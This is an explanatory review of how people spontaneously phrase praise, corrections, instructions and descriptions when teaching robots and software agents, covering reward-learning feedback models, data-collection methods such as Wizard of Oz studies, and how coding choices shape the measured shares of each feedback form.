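# How people spontaneously phrase feedback when teaching agents and robots

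## What kinds of things do people say when they teach, and what do reward learners assume about them?

People who teach a robot or a computer program in their own words praise it, scold it, give it orders, tell it afterwards what it should have done and explain what they like. Researchers in robotics, machine learning and cognitive science collect and count these remarks, partly to find out how people teach and partly because the findings matter for reward learners. A reward learner is a system that estimates what a person values from what that person says or does, and it always has a built-in assumption about how people behave when they teach. If that assumption is wrong, the system can draw the wrong conclusion from a sensible remark.

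In these studies, a teacher gives feedback to a learner, which may be a robot, a program or sometimes another person. An utterance is one stretch of speech or typed text from the teacher. An episode is one round in which the learner acts and the teacher may respond.

### A robot in the wrong room

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a household cleaning robot. Its makers can program it to plug itself into an outlet, but they cannot know whether a particular owner wants it to charge in the living room or the kitchen. If an owner who prefers the living room comes home to find the robot in the kitchen, she might complain, "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen." She might also scold it with "Bad robot," or point out its mistake by saying "You should have gone to the living room." Or she might tell it what to do next, as in "Go and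 charge in the living room." If the robot had picked the right room, she could have just said "Great job."

Teachers give evaluative feedback when they judge what the learner did, as in "Bad robot" or "Great job." They give imperative feedback when they say afterward what the learner should have done, as in "You should have gone to the living room." They give descriptive feedback when they say which properties of the world are good or bad, as in "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen." The same kind of statement made before the learner acts is a description.

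"Go and charge in the living room" is an instruction about what to do next. It resembles imperative feedback, which Sumers and colleagues call a retrospective version of a command, and many classifications put the two together. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, group advice about actions, demonstrations and spoken corrections in a single category, "instruct". But instructions and imperative feedback serve different purposes. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, treat an instruction as part of a policy, the learner's current rule for choosing actions. The instruction covers only some situations, so in their model a literal-minded learner acts at random when the named action is unavailable. Imperative feedback is about something that has already happened. The robot cannot change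 where it charged last night, so the feedback is useful only if the robot learns something more general from it.

The boundaries between the forms are less clear than the definitions suggest. Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024), in *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, imagine a pupil who answers 25 to 18 + 17. A teacher could mark the answer wrong, supply 35, or say "you forgot to carry over the tens term". Rewording that last remark as "you should have carried over the tens term" turns it into their example of imperative feedback, though the pupil learns much the same thing. Any count of how often people use each form therefore depends a little on how the coders treat wording. Descriptive feedback is the loosest category. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) allows that any declarative statement about the task could belong to it.

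### Rewards, features and weights

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the teacher values it. Much of the work on learning from feedback writes it as a weighted sum:

R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, φ(s, a) lists the features of the outcome that might matter, and w lists the reward weights, one number per feature for how much it counts. Sumers and colleagues use a version in which each feature is either present (1) or absent (0).

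Suppose the robot tracks three features: charging in the living room, charging in the kitchen, and blocking a doorway. The owner's weights for them are +5, −4 and −3. Charging in the living room clear of the door scores 5, charging there but in the doorway scores 5 − 3 = 2, and charging in the kitchen clear of the door scores −4. The robot has the list of features but not the weights, so learning what the owner wants means estimating three numbers.

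Because the contributions only add up, these three features cannot express the preference of an owner who minds the robot being in the kitchen only when she is there too. Someone has to add a fourth feature, "robot and owner both in the kitchen". Sumers and colleagues interpret "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" this way.

Recent papers still use the weighted sum of features. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a semi-autonomous car, and two papers from October 2026, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), use it for robots. The second of these also allows for the learner's list of features being wrong. When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the system adds a feature for the laptop, widens it to cover all electronics, and drops an irrelevant feature about a bowl.

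Reward models for language models can take the same form (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), but their features are internal activations of the network, 4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B. People have no words for individual activations, so a teacher cannot refer to one the way the robot's owner can refer to the kitchen.

### What each remark points at

The forms differ in where a learner has to look to find out what a remark is about.

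| Utterance | Form | What it points at |
|---|---|---|
| "Great job" | Evaluative | Whatever the robot did in this episode |
| "You should have gone to the living room" | Imperative | An action the robot did not take |
| "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" | Descriptive | A feature, directly |
| "Go and charge in the living room" | Instruction | The robot's next action |

Sumers and colleagues represent the first three rows numerically. Their learner extracts from each utterance a sentiment, which is a positive or negative number, and a list f of the features that the utterance concerns. For evaluative feedback, the learner fills f by counting the features of its own behaviour in the episode, so "Great job" can only be understood by someone who saw what the learner did. For imperative feedback, it identifies the actions that the words refer to ("Top left would have been better", in the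 collecting game they used) and counts the features of those actions. For descriptive feedback, it marks the features that the teacher names. The learner then scales f so that its entries add up to one and each form carries equal weight.

For example, a robot that learns only from praise charges in the living room, beside the window, and its owner says "Great job". Both features were present, so f is ½ for each, and the sentiment gives information only about the average of the two weights. If the sentiment is +10, weights of 10 and 10 fit it, but so do 20 and 0, or 0 and 20. The robot cannot tell whether the owner likes it in the living room or by a window until it has charged in other places and received feedback on those too. "I like you in the living room" puts all of f on the living room, which sets that weight at about 10 but leaves the window's weight undetermined.

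### From a remark to an estimate

To get from words to weights, a learner needs a feedback model: an assumption about how a teacher's values and the learner's behaviour produce the feedback that the teacher gives. Written as a probability it is

P(u | w, τ)

the chance that a teacher with weights w, having watched behaviour τ, produces utterance u. Bayes' rule then turns it round. The probability of a set of weights after hearing the utterance is proportional to P(u | w, τ) times the probability the learner gave those weights beforehand.

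The same praise for the same behaviour can lead a robot to different conclusions, depending on its assumptions about how people talk. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that its owner wants it in the living room and that she doesn't care. It charges in the living room and hears "Great job". If its feedback model assumes that owners who want it there say this 60% of the time and indifferent owners 20% of the time, the probability that she wants it there rises from 50% to 75%. If the model assumes that indifferent owners are polite and also say it 60% of the time, the probability stays at 50%.

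In Sumers and colleagues' model, the sentiment of a teacher's feedback equals f · w plus random noise, so teachers speak warmly in proportion to how much they value the relevant features. In a footnote, the researchers mention an alternative model in which the teacher responds to the preferences that the learner's behaviour seems to reveal, rather than to the behaviour itself. "Bad robot" would then be a comment on the robot's apparent preference for kitchens.

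*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats any piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, each linked to some behaviour of the robot. It assumes that the probability of a person choosing an option rises exponentially with the reward of the linked behaviour. A single number, β, sets how reliably people choose the best option. The model also covers the off switch, where the options are to press it or do nothing. Pressing it suggests that stopping was better than whatever the robot was about to do.

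For speech, the options are all the things the person might have said. A robot that never moves would literally obey "Do not go into the water." But a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so, and a learner that considers the alternatives can rule out that reading. This is called pragmatic inference: working out what a speaker means from their choice of words as well as the literal content. It depends heavily on the feedback model, and Sumers and colleagues (2022) warn that a listener with a wrong model of the speaker will make wrong inferences.

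Recent systems use a language model for part of the interpretation. Abi Nader and colleagues say it is not feasible to specify how people generate free-form utterances from their preferences. In their system, a language model takes the utterance and proposes a change to the weights, with a confidence for each feature. The confidence is moderate for "Stay away!" when a puddle and a traffic cone are both nearby, and high for "Stay away from cones". The system then treats the proposal as a noisy measurement of the difference between the user's weights and its own current estimate. This approach still relies on a model of feedback, in which people speak to reduce that difference.

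### Asking for one form, or letting people talk

A designer can avoid much of this difficulty by deciding beforehand what the teacher may say. Sumers and colleagues contrast asking for a particular form of language with eliciting whatever people naturally produce.

A system can solicit feedback by giving people buttons or by accepting only commands. Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) describes TAMER, a framework in which a trainer watches the learner and signals approval or disapproval, either with a button or by saying "good" or "bad". The most common form of solicited feedback for training language models is the comparison, where a person sees two responses and picks the better one. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer. Comparisons are usually modeled with the Bradley–Terry model, in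 which the probability of choosing the first response depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 in favor of the first response gives about 88%.

When a person compares options on a screen, the designer knows exactly what the options were, but when the person speaks freely, the learner has to guess what else they might have said. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may guess wrong. Metz and colleagues, however, call pairwise comparison a very limited way to give feedback. An owner choosing between two video clips of a charging robot could not mention that the trouble is the kitchen. People who volunteer feedback also choose what to comment on and when, and those choices are lost when the system asks all the questions. Jeon and colleagues similarly note that the form of feedback is a clue to what the person wants,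 since someone who turns a robot off has decided against correcting it or speaking to it.

### Six assumptions

Reward learners have to be built on assumptions about how people give feedback, and six of these recur across designs. Few systems rely on all six, and researchers built several of the systems below to work without one of them.

1. The learner knows in advance which form the feedback will take. A button press is an evaluation and a typed command is a command, because the interface accepts nothing else. Sumers and colleagues observe that earlier algorithms generally operate on one form each. Their own learner accepts all three, and has to classify each utterance before it can use it.

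2. Evaluation judges only what the learner has just done. Knox and Stone treat the trainer's signal as a direct label on the last few actions. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, likewise assume in their algorithm SABL that feedback depends only on the most recent situation and the action that the learner took in it. "Great job" could not then be encouragement for the next attempt.

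3. The same act gets the same feedback, whatever the learner's record. A robot that charges in the kitchen after a week of blocking the front door hears what it would have heard after a month of faultless evenings in the living room. Feedback that depends on how the learner usually behaves, as well as on the action, is policy-dependent. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, identify the opposite assumption in TAMER, in SABL and in Policy Shaping, a method that takes feedback as evidence about whether an action was right. Knox and Stone did suspect that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves, and wanted a learning method that could follow the drift.

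4. Silence has a fixed meaning. TAMER makes no update when the trainer is silent, on the grounds that the trainer may have stopped paying attention. Other learners count silence as a reward of zero. SABL has two parameters for how often a trainer says nothing after a right action and after a wrong one; for a trainer who rewards and never punishes, silence becomes evidence of a mistake. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, compare a learner that reads silence as approval with one that reads it as disapproval. In each of these designs one rule covers all of a teacher's silences.

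5. An utterance is complete and true. The literal listener in the 2022 paper by Sumers and colleagues discards every set of weights that contradicts a description. The "pragmatic" learner in the earlier paper goes further and lowers the weights of all the features that the teacher left out, on the principle that people mention what matters. If the owner complains about the kitchen and says nothing about doorways, doorways become less valuable in the robot's estimate. Abi Nader and colleagues note that some other systems treat instructions as clean and self-contained.

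6. Teachers are interchangeable. Cederborg and colleagues set the chance that a teacher's judgment is correct at 70% for everyone. One approving signal then makes an action 70% likely to be good, and two make it about 84% likely, whoever sent them. The standard model for comparisons has one reward function and no term for who did the comparing, so the choices of a thousand people enter it exactly as one person's would.

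## How is natural teaching language collected, and how does the method shape it?

To study how people teach a robot in their own words, researchers need a robot that can understand them. Kaochar, Torres Peralta and colleagues (2011) wrote in *Human Natural Instruction of a Simulated Electronic Student* that no such student existed yet, and many studies put a person in the robot's place instead. In these studies, what teachers say depends partly on who they think is listening and partly on how the learner can respond.

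### A person in the robot's place

The most open arrangement is to pair two people and tell both that their partner is human. *TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021) paired crowdworkers to do chores in a simulated home. The Commander knew the chore and could look up where things were. The Follower moved the robot and had to find out everything else by typed chat, with no fixed turns. Followers made real mistakes and Commanders corrected them, which makes the setting useful for studying feedback. But the Commanders knew they were writing to a person, and *SCOUT* (Lukin, Bonial and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that people instruct robots differently than they instruct people. Some of the praise in *TEACh* may also be ordinary courtesy between coworkers.

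In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person controls a machine that the teacher believes is autonomous. Kaochar and colleagues chose this method because, in an earlier study, people teaching a limited learning program called Mable began doing something like programming once they noticed what it could not do. The Wizard of Oz method is also biased, because the hidden person understands far more than the robots of the time did. Wizards can also be slow. In one SCOUT exchange reproduced in *Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* (2024), the speaker waited about 45 seconds to hear that the robot could not see an overhead light.

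SCOUT allows a comparison between how people talk to a hidden person and to a live system. Its participants spoke to a remote robot that was searching a house. In the first three experiments, one hidden experimenter handled the conversation and another drove the robot. In the fourth, a dialogue system trained on earlier sessions handled the conversation. Participants used 320 different words across 30 dialogues with the automated system, compared with 661 to 738 in samples of the same size with a hidden experimenter, although they spoke about as many words in total. The third and fourth experiments both used a simulated house, so simulation does not explain the drop. Lukin and colleagues suspect that people simplified their speech, or stopped trying new phrasings, because of the system's limits. Its speech recognition had an error rate of 25%. Data collected with a live system is therefore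 good evidence of how people talk to that system, but probably understates the variety they would use with a better one.

What the teacher can see also affects what they say. In *A Corpus-based Analysis of Route Instructions in Human-Robot Interaction*, Koulouri and Lauria had 16 students guide a simulated robot around a town by typed messages. Another 16 students secretly played the robot after only a short demonstration of the controls. Guides who could watch the robot's surroundings gave instructions in 71% of their turns and asked questions in 4%, compared with 32% for questions among guides who had only a map of the town.

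### Written tasks, buttons and logs

Some studies collect teaching language without a learner. *The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (Xu and Wu, 2026) concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a sentence into robot movements. Xu and Wu showed 50 people demonstrations of 15 tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person, which produced 750 texts. Participants chose their own wording, and the texts are easy to compare because everyone was writing about the same events. But no learner acts on the texts, so participants have nothing to praise or correct, and the method can yield only instructions and descriptions.

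Menus restrict the teacher's wording. Kaochar and colleagues built an interface for teaching a simulated unmanned aircraft to pick out cargo boats. Their 12 teachers could demonstrate a procedure, label objects on a map, or send one to three happy or frowning faces. They used the faces least, but this is weak evidence about how often people want to evaluate, because a teacher can't give a reason with a frowning face. Teachers sent 62.5% of the faces in the last of three phases and 7.5% in the first, so feedback would have looked even rarer in a shorter lesson.

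Researchers can study natural language outside the laboratory by using logs of real use. *How do people talk with a robot?* (Lee and Makatchev, 2009) analysed the logs of a robot receptionist in a busy academic building and found that users varied greatly in how far they followed the social norms of human conversation. Such logs are attractive because nobody gave the users a task, but that also means researchers have to guess what each person wanted. Researchers face the same difficulty with chat logs from language-model assistants.

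Any transcript, however it was collected, will miss judgements that the teacher keeps to herself. Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, recorded 240 scripted conversations between 40 people and a robot that made deliberate mistakes, such as interrupting or saying something irrelevant. After replying to each robot remark, participants used a button to report whether it had been a mistake. They flagged 27% of 2,600 exchanges. People often noticed an error without showing it. Human raters who watched the videos identified only around half of the planted miscommunications, and computer-vision models did only slightly better than chance. The robot was explaining recipes rather than learning, so the figures may not apply to teaching.

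### The Arizona transcripts

*Fall 2009 Human-Instructable Computing Wizard of OZ Studies* (Morrison, Fasel and Cohen, 2010; technical report TR10-05) contains 11 lessons from the University of Arizona. The collection is small, but it includes long stretches of teaching, with the learner's replies and the time of each message. The participants were graduate students and staff in the computer science department, so they don't represent the general public, though Kaochar and colleagues note that they knew little about robots or artificial agents.

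Six of the lessons took place in WubbleWorld, a simulated 3D world whose characters can walk and carry blocks. The student was another volunteer, who knew that the teacher was human, but the experimenters told the teacher that the student was an intelligent automated agent. In the other five lessons, a volunteer behind a partition operated Charlie, a small wheeled robot with a claw, while the teacher tried to get it to find and hide "treasure" among foam blocks. Charlie's operator knew about the deception, had to keep quiet, and could reply at most with stock phrases such as "I didn't understand".

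The WubbleWorld teachers had to teach the student to build a wall and hide behind it. The wall needed small red blocks at the base, long blue ones on top, and enough height to hide the student from an observer. Teachers also had to explain line of sight, prepare the student for several observers at once, and check that it had understood. Morrison and colleagues wanted a lesson that required definitions, conditions and a procedure, without steering teachers toward a particular way of teaching it. Teachers mixed all three with step-by-step orders and brief evaluations.

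In three of the six lessons, a "text scrambler" garbled the teacher's messages to the student. About 80 words passed through intact. The program replaced the letters of other words at random, keeping consonants and vowels in their places, so that "wall" became "jurs" throughout the lesson unless the student correctly guessed its meaning. After a correct guess, the word was readable. The scrambler was meant to imitate a learner who has to pick up vocabulary during the lesson. Teachers saw only their own original words.

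The choice of protected words affected which feedback students could read. The list included "yes", "no", "good" and "bad" but not "red", "blue" or "wall", so students could read a plain verdict but not the features that might have explained it. Subtler verdicts were also garbled. In one lesson the student asked "is that what you want", the teacher answered "almost", and the student saw "ortill". After the student complained several times, the teacher explained that "almost means a good start", but only "a good start" was legible. Teachers could not see the garbling, but they could see which remarks worked, so these lessons may have pushed them toward short verdicts.

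In one of the unscrambled lessons, a teacher had asked for a block on the ground and then had to write "no, the blocks need to be on the ground, not on top". The student replied "oops". (The commas are a guess, because the database replaced most punctuation with hyphens. For the same reason, readers have to work out from the context which messages were questions.)

### The larger collections

Most of the larger collections come from tasks in which the robot carries out orders and does not learn.

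| Collection | Partner and task | Size | Feedback on the learner's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison and colleagues | Hidden person; wall-building and treasure | 11 lessons | Yes, but unlabelled |
| Lukin and colleagues, SCOUT | Hidden person or automated system; searching a house | 93 Commanders, 278 dialogues, 89,056 utterances | Mostly commands |
| Koulouri and Lauria | Hidden person; routes through a town | 16 users, 96 dialogues, 1,100 user turns | Corrections, but no label for evaluation |
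| Padmakumar and colleagues, TEACh | Known human partner; household chores | 3,047 sessions, over 45,000 utterances | Yes, with labels for praise and criticism |
| Xu and Wu | No learner; written instructions | 50 people, 750 texts | None |

HuRIC, a corpus that Bastianelli and colleagues published in 2014, holds spoken commands for household robots, so it is evidence about instructions only.

The part of SCOUT that is useful here is smaller than its headline figure, because only 25,386 of its utterances come from Commanders. The rest are messages to and from the people or software running the robot. SCOUT's labels for what a speaker is doing include thanks, acceptance and rejection, but the researchers applied them to just 569 utterances. The route corpus uses the labels instruct, explain, query, reply, clarify and greet. When one user typed "you are at your destination", the coders labelled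 it "explain", though a robot could reasonably have taken it as a sign of success.

TEACh has the most useful labels. Gella, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Dialog Acts for Task-Driven Embodied Agents*, hired annotators to sort 39,500 of its utterances into 18 dialogue acts, or categories of what a remark does in a conversation. The annotators labelled 11,019 as instructions, 6,946 as statements about object locations and similar details, 2,745 as positive feedback and only 46 as negative feedback. The imbalance may come partly from the choice of sessions. Padmakumar and colleagues collected 4,365 but released only the successful ones, which leaves out those in which the Follower never managed the chore and the Commander probably had most to criticise.

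The datasets used to train robots are far narrower than any of these. In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) examined five datasets common in work on vision-language-action models and found that fewer than 2% of the instructions in each were unique. This is partly because the datasets pair one command with many recordings of a robot carrying it out, but that repetition doesn't explain their small vocabularies as easily. RT-1, a dataset of kitchen tasks, has more than 3.7 million instructions built from 49 distinct words. These include "pick", "sponge" and "jalapeno", but not "good", "bad", "no" or "not", so the instructions can't express praise or a simple prohibition.

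Across all the datasets Wanna and colleagues studied, which included SCOUT and some ordinary chatbot training data, fewer than 1% of commands contained a negation. SCOUT was much more varied, with about 39% of its Commanders' sentences unique. The researchers suggest Wizard of Oz collection, in which a hidden person controls the robot, as one way to get more varied instructions. To collect feedback this way, the hidden person would also have to play a robot that is learning.

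### How counting changes the result

Two researchers can read the same transcript, agree about every word of it, and still report different shares of praise and instruction.

Suppose a teacher guides a robot through four episodes of stacking blocks. In the first, she sends six messages: "Pick up the red block", "Left", "Left again", "Stop", "Put it down" and "Good". In the second and third, the robot manages alone, and she writes only "Good" each time. In the fourth, it starts with a blue block, and she writes "No, red blocks go at the bottom."

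That last message contains a verdict and a rule, so a coder counts ten utterances if they split it and nine messages if they don't.

| What the coder counts | Evaluative | Instruction | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 10 utterances | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Share of 9 messages, one label each | 33% | 56% | 11% |
| Share of 4 episodes containing the form | 100% | 25% | 25% |

Instructions are the most common form in the first two rows. In the third, they appear in only a quarter of episodes, while evaluation appears in all of them. The second row is correct only if the coder labels the last message as descriptive. If she labels it as evaluative, the descriptive share falls to zero and the lesson's only explanation disappears from the results. The third row is the relevant one for a reward learner that updates once per episode, while the first matters more for a system that interprets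 each remark.

Collections differ in what they count as one unit. Lukin and colleagues split "go to the map and take a picture" into two utterances. Koulouri and Lauria report that 59% of user turns, excluding greetings, were instructions, but those 561 turns contained 798 separate instructions. Counting each instruction as a unit and keeping every other turn whole would raise the share to about two thirds. Gella and colleagues let annotators divide an utterance when it served more than one purpose, and the annotators divided 7% of utterances.

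The boundaries between labels can matter as much as the unit. In the TEACh scheme, "great job" is positive feedback, but "perfect" is the example for the label "acknowledge". Positive feedback makes up about 10% of the labels on Commanders' speech. Counting all their acknowledgements as praise would raise that to about 17%. Many acknowledgements are presumably just "ok", so the true figure could lie anywhere between the two.

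Hand coding is slow, so researchers may label large collections with a classifier instead. Wanna and colleagues labelled datasets by hand if they had fewer than 600 unique sentences and used a program for larger ones, checking a sample by hand to estimate its errors. On TEACh, two annotators who labelled the same 235 utterances reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. Gella and colleagues trained a language model on the labels, and its output matched the human labels for 84% to 89% of test utterances, depending on the test set and how much of the conversation the model received.

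That is good enough for estimating how common instructions are, but not for counting rare forms. If a classifier wrongly marked 1% of the TEACh utterances as negative feedback, it would add nearly 400 false cases to the 46 that annotators found.

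## How often do people evaluate, instruct or describe?

The most detailed figures come from a game that Sumers and colleagues built for their study of reward learning. Teachers in the game evaluated the learner in most episodes, described what was valuable in about a third, and rarely said what the learner should have done. In household chores and block-building, by contrast, instructions are the most common and evaluations make up a small share.

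### A game with coloured shapes

Sumers and colleagues recruited 208 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and formed 104 pairs of teacher and learner. The learner used the arrow keys to steer a robot around a screen with 20 objects, five in each corner. Each object was worth between −10 and 10 points. Both players saw its colour and shape, but only the teacher saw its value. Each pair played ten episodes, with new objects every time. In each episode the learner had eight seconds, enough to reach one corner, and then the teacher could type as much as they liked. Both players earned the same bonus, based on the learner's score.

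An object's colour determined whether it was good or bad, and its shape determined how good or bad. For one teacher, pink squares might be worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3. The researchers shuffled the colours and shapes to make 36 versions, so teachers had different preferences to convey. A sentence or two would be enough to describe most of the reward function in any version.

Evaluative feedback included "Keep it up excellent" and "Not a good move". Descriptive feedback included "The light-blue squares are high valued" and "I think Yellow is bad". Imperative feedback always referred to a cluster of objects, as in "Top left would have been better".

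Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of episodes, descriptive feedback in 34% and imperative feedback in 6%. These add up to 103% because an episode counts once for every form it contains. We can't tell from these figures how many episodes mixed forms. If every episode contained feedback, the share could be as low as 2%. But teachers could also send an empty message. If 37% of episodes had no feedback, every description and imperative could have come alongside an evaluation, and the share could be as high as 40%.

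The paper reports a total of 1,040 messages, which is also the number of episodes (104 pairs with ten episodes each). Teachers often sent several messages in an episode, so the total can't be a count of separate messages. All three percentages are therefore best read as shares of episodes.

Sumers and colleagues used a program to assign the forms. To build it, they labelled 685 utterances from pilot experiments by form and trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in them. Its weighted F1 score was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines how often the classifier is right when it uses a label with how many of the true cases it finds. Common forms count for more in a weighted average, so the score is weak evidence of how well the classifier identifies imperatives. If imperatives made up 6% of the labelled utterances, a classifier that scored 0.55 on them and 0.88 on the other two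 forms would still average 0.86.

The counts also depend on how the program labelled messages. It split them at punctuation marks, including commas, and labelled each piece separately. A message such as "Nice, but pink squares are worth more" would therefore make its episode both evaluative and descriptive, and one polite word is enough to add an episode to the 63%. The classifier also had only three labels, so a greeting or a joke had to count as one of them.

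Teachers had plenty to praise, since fewer than one in five episodes (about 194 of 1,040) appear to have ended with a negative score. This estimate is based on the data used to train a neural network, for which the researchers discarded positive-scoring episodes until they had as many positive as negative ones, leaving 388 episodes in total. Teachers also shifted from description towards evaluation as learners improved, so a shorter game would probably have produced a lower share of evaluative feedback.

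Praise gave the learner little new information, since both players saw the score after each episode. Descriptions were more useful because they also applied to the next set of objects. Teachers nevertheless evaluated in nearly twice as many episodes as they described. Their descriptions mostly named things that were good. Descriptions with negative sentiment, like the one about yellow, were so rare that the neural network never learned to handle them properly.

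### Were imperatives rare because they were hard to put into words?

Sumers and colleagues explain the 6% by saying that the best path was harder to state than the features that made objects valuable. A learner could go to any of four corners and collect one or more of the five objects there, so there were 124 possible combinations. Describing the best one takes a long sentence, but a teacher can name valuable features in as few as two words, such as "pink squares".

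This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because teachers could name a corner instead of spelling out the path. "Top left would have been better" is no longer than the remark about light-blue squares. But naming a corner was little help for the next episode, which had different objects. Teachers may have avoided imperatives as much because they were uninformative as because they were awkward.

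If the main obstacle to giving instructions is that actions are hard to name, people should instruct a learner more often when actions have everyday names. They do in TEACh, where a Commander guides a Follower through household chores. Gella and colleagues' counts for each speaker imply that 43% of the labels on Commanders' speech are instructions, such as "fill the mug with coffee". Another 27% cover the locations of objects and similar details, 10% are praise and 0.2% are criticism. Instructions also dominated in Koulouri and Lauria's route-giving study, where actions were just as easy to name.

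These tasks also differ from the game in ways other than naming. TEACh Followers had to ask what the chore was, and they requested instructions about 4,000 times. Commanders could speak before and during the work, whereas teachers in the game could speak only after the episode ended. Padmakumar and colleagues also encouraged participants to mention only information relevant to the task, which may have reduced the praise.

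The number of instructions also depends on how finely the Commander breaks up the chore. Some Commanders opened with the goal ("can you make me a coffee please?") and left the details to the Follower. Others went through the chore step by step, and some did both. Asking for the same coffee can therefore count as one instruction, or as six if the Commander lists six steps.

Remarks in TEACh's second-largest group, such as "Knife is behind the sink", describe the kitchen but not what anyone prefers, so they aren't the kind of description a reward learner needs. Gella and colleagues had no label for statements about what is valuable, so we can't tell from their counts how common such statements were.

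The 63% for the game is a share of episodes and the 10% for TEACh is a share of labels, so these figures don't show that evaluation was six times as common in the game. If Commanders spread their praise evenly across TEACh sessions, nearly nine in ten sessions contained some.

### Building a wall

Kaochar and colleagues report that teachers in the six WubbleWorld lessons tightly interleaved description, instruction and evaluation. While taking the student through the steps, a teacher would define a term ("this is a red block"), state a rule ("put red boxes first") and comment on the result ("that was good"). Teachers rarely said where a procedure began or ended.

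The transcripts that Morrison and colleagues published show how quickly a teacher could switch between evaluating and instructing. In six consecutive messages from one lesson, the teacher wrote "that's a good start", told the student to place the box it was holding, wrote "good" and then "two more", complained "why do you mess them up", and then wrote "that's good". Later she wrote "if your red boxes lined up on grid it would be better", which is close to descriptive feedback because she named a property that would improve the wall.

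The lesson of 28 September 2009 is short enough to sort by hand. The teacher sent 44 messages:

- 21 instructions (48%), such as "put another red box next to it"
- 13 statements about the scene (30%), such as "the blocks blocked the tree"
- 5 evaluations (11%), four of them "good" and one "good job"
- 4 rules (9%), such as "the blue box must go on top of the red boxes"
- 1 "yes" in answer to a question (2%)

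Another coder might classify a few of these differently. "Put red boxes first" counts as an instruction here because of its wording, but Kaochar and colleagues call it a rule. Even so, the shares are very close to those for TEACh Commanders. In both tasks, learners had to find out what to do, and the teacher could tell them during the task.

Other teachers gave the same lesson differently. On 19 October, a teacher praised the student about a dozen times in 95 messages and used much warmer language ("excellent", "that looks fantastic", "You are a great student"). In one of the lessons with garbled text, the teacher wrote "good" once in 45 messages. That student understood few of the words and made less progress, so the teacher's manner may not be the only reason for the scarce praise.

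When WubbleWorld teachers rejected something, they usually added a new instruction or a reason. Eleven of their messages across the six lessons consist of "no" or begin with it. Teachers followed three of these with a new instruction and three with a reason, either in the same message or the next, as in the correction about blocks that belonged on the ground. Four of the other five were replies to something the student had written, such as "are you in line of kigrt?" (the student's garbled version of "line of sight"). In the one remaining case, a teacher rejected the student's action and offered no help.

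None of the six teachers ever wrote "you should have". This is relevant to why imperative feedback was so rare in the shape game. Blocks and their placement are easy to describe, so difficulty can't explain the absence. But a misplaced block could still be moved, so the teacher could give another instruction instead of saying what the student should have done. Six lessons are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that people use imperative feedback mainly when it is too late for an instruction.

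The learner's ability to answer also affected the mix. Kaochar and colleagues found all the same kinds of teaching in the five lessons with the wheeled robot Charlie. In the two lessons where the robot could not reply, the teaching resembled programming: teachers walked it through the task and only occasionally stated a condition. In the three lessons where it could reply with stock phrases, teachers asked more questions and set small tests. With so few lessons in each group, the evidence is only suggestive, but a silent learner may receive more instructions just because it cannot reply.

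### Testing the learner

Some teachers spend much of the lesson asking questions, which don't fit under evaluating, instructing or describing. One WubbleWorld teacher asked "can you see me" in 16 messages to check that the student understood line of sight. The assignment required such checks, which partly explains the number of questions.

*Unpacking Human Teachers’ Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning* (Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan, 2021) found that teachers tested the learner without being told to. Ten people used a video call to teach a simulated robot to build walls. Ramaraj played the robot, and the participants knew this. She followed a fixed set of responses that let the robot learn a colour, shape or relation from one example. If a teacher used the phrase "right of" before teaching it, the robot answered "I don't know right of".

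The researchers sorted teachers' intentions into five types. Teachers informed the robot of something new ("All these objects are cylinders"). They expanded on what it knew, sometimes with a counterexample, as when one teacher scattered a finished wall and said "This is not a blue wall." They also evaluated the robot, corrected its knowledge when it lacked a concept, and revised their own wording when it did not understand.

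In this study, "evaluate" means finding out what the learner knows, for example by asking "Is this a wall?" or telling the robot to build one, which differs from its meaning in the shape game. None of the five intentions is specifically for praise. When a teacher said "Good job" after the robot completed a wall, Ramaraj and colleagues interpreted it as informing the robot that its belief was correct. They also use "instructions" for all 493 turns that teachers addressed to the robot, including definitions and questions, so percentages based on the published labels would count every turn as an instruction.

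The study is more useful for showing how much teachers differ on one task. One lesson took 46 turns and another 223. Three teachers mainly informed and tested, and three others often expanded on earlier material. Few corrected the robot much, and only two often revised their own wording. A doctoral student in English literature began with examples of colours and shapes, tested the robot on them and worked up to walls, while one in human–computer interaction started by building a wall and narrating each step.

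Such differences can distort a pooled count. The longest lesson supplied at least 19% of the 1,142 turns in the dataset, so that teacher's habits would have roughly twice the influence of an average participant's. The shape game avoids this because every teacher contributes exactly ten episodes, however much they type.

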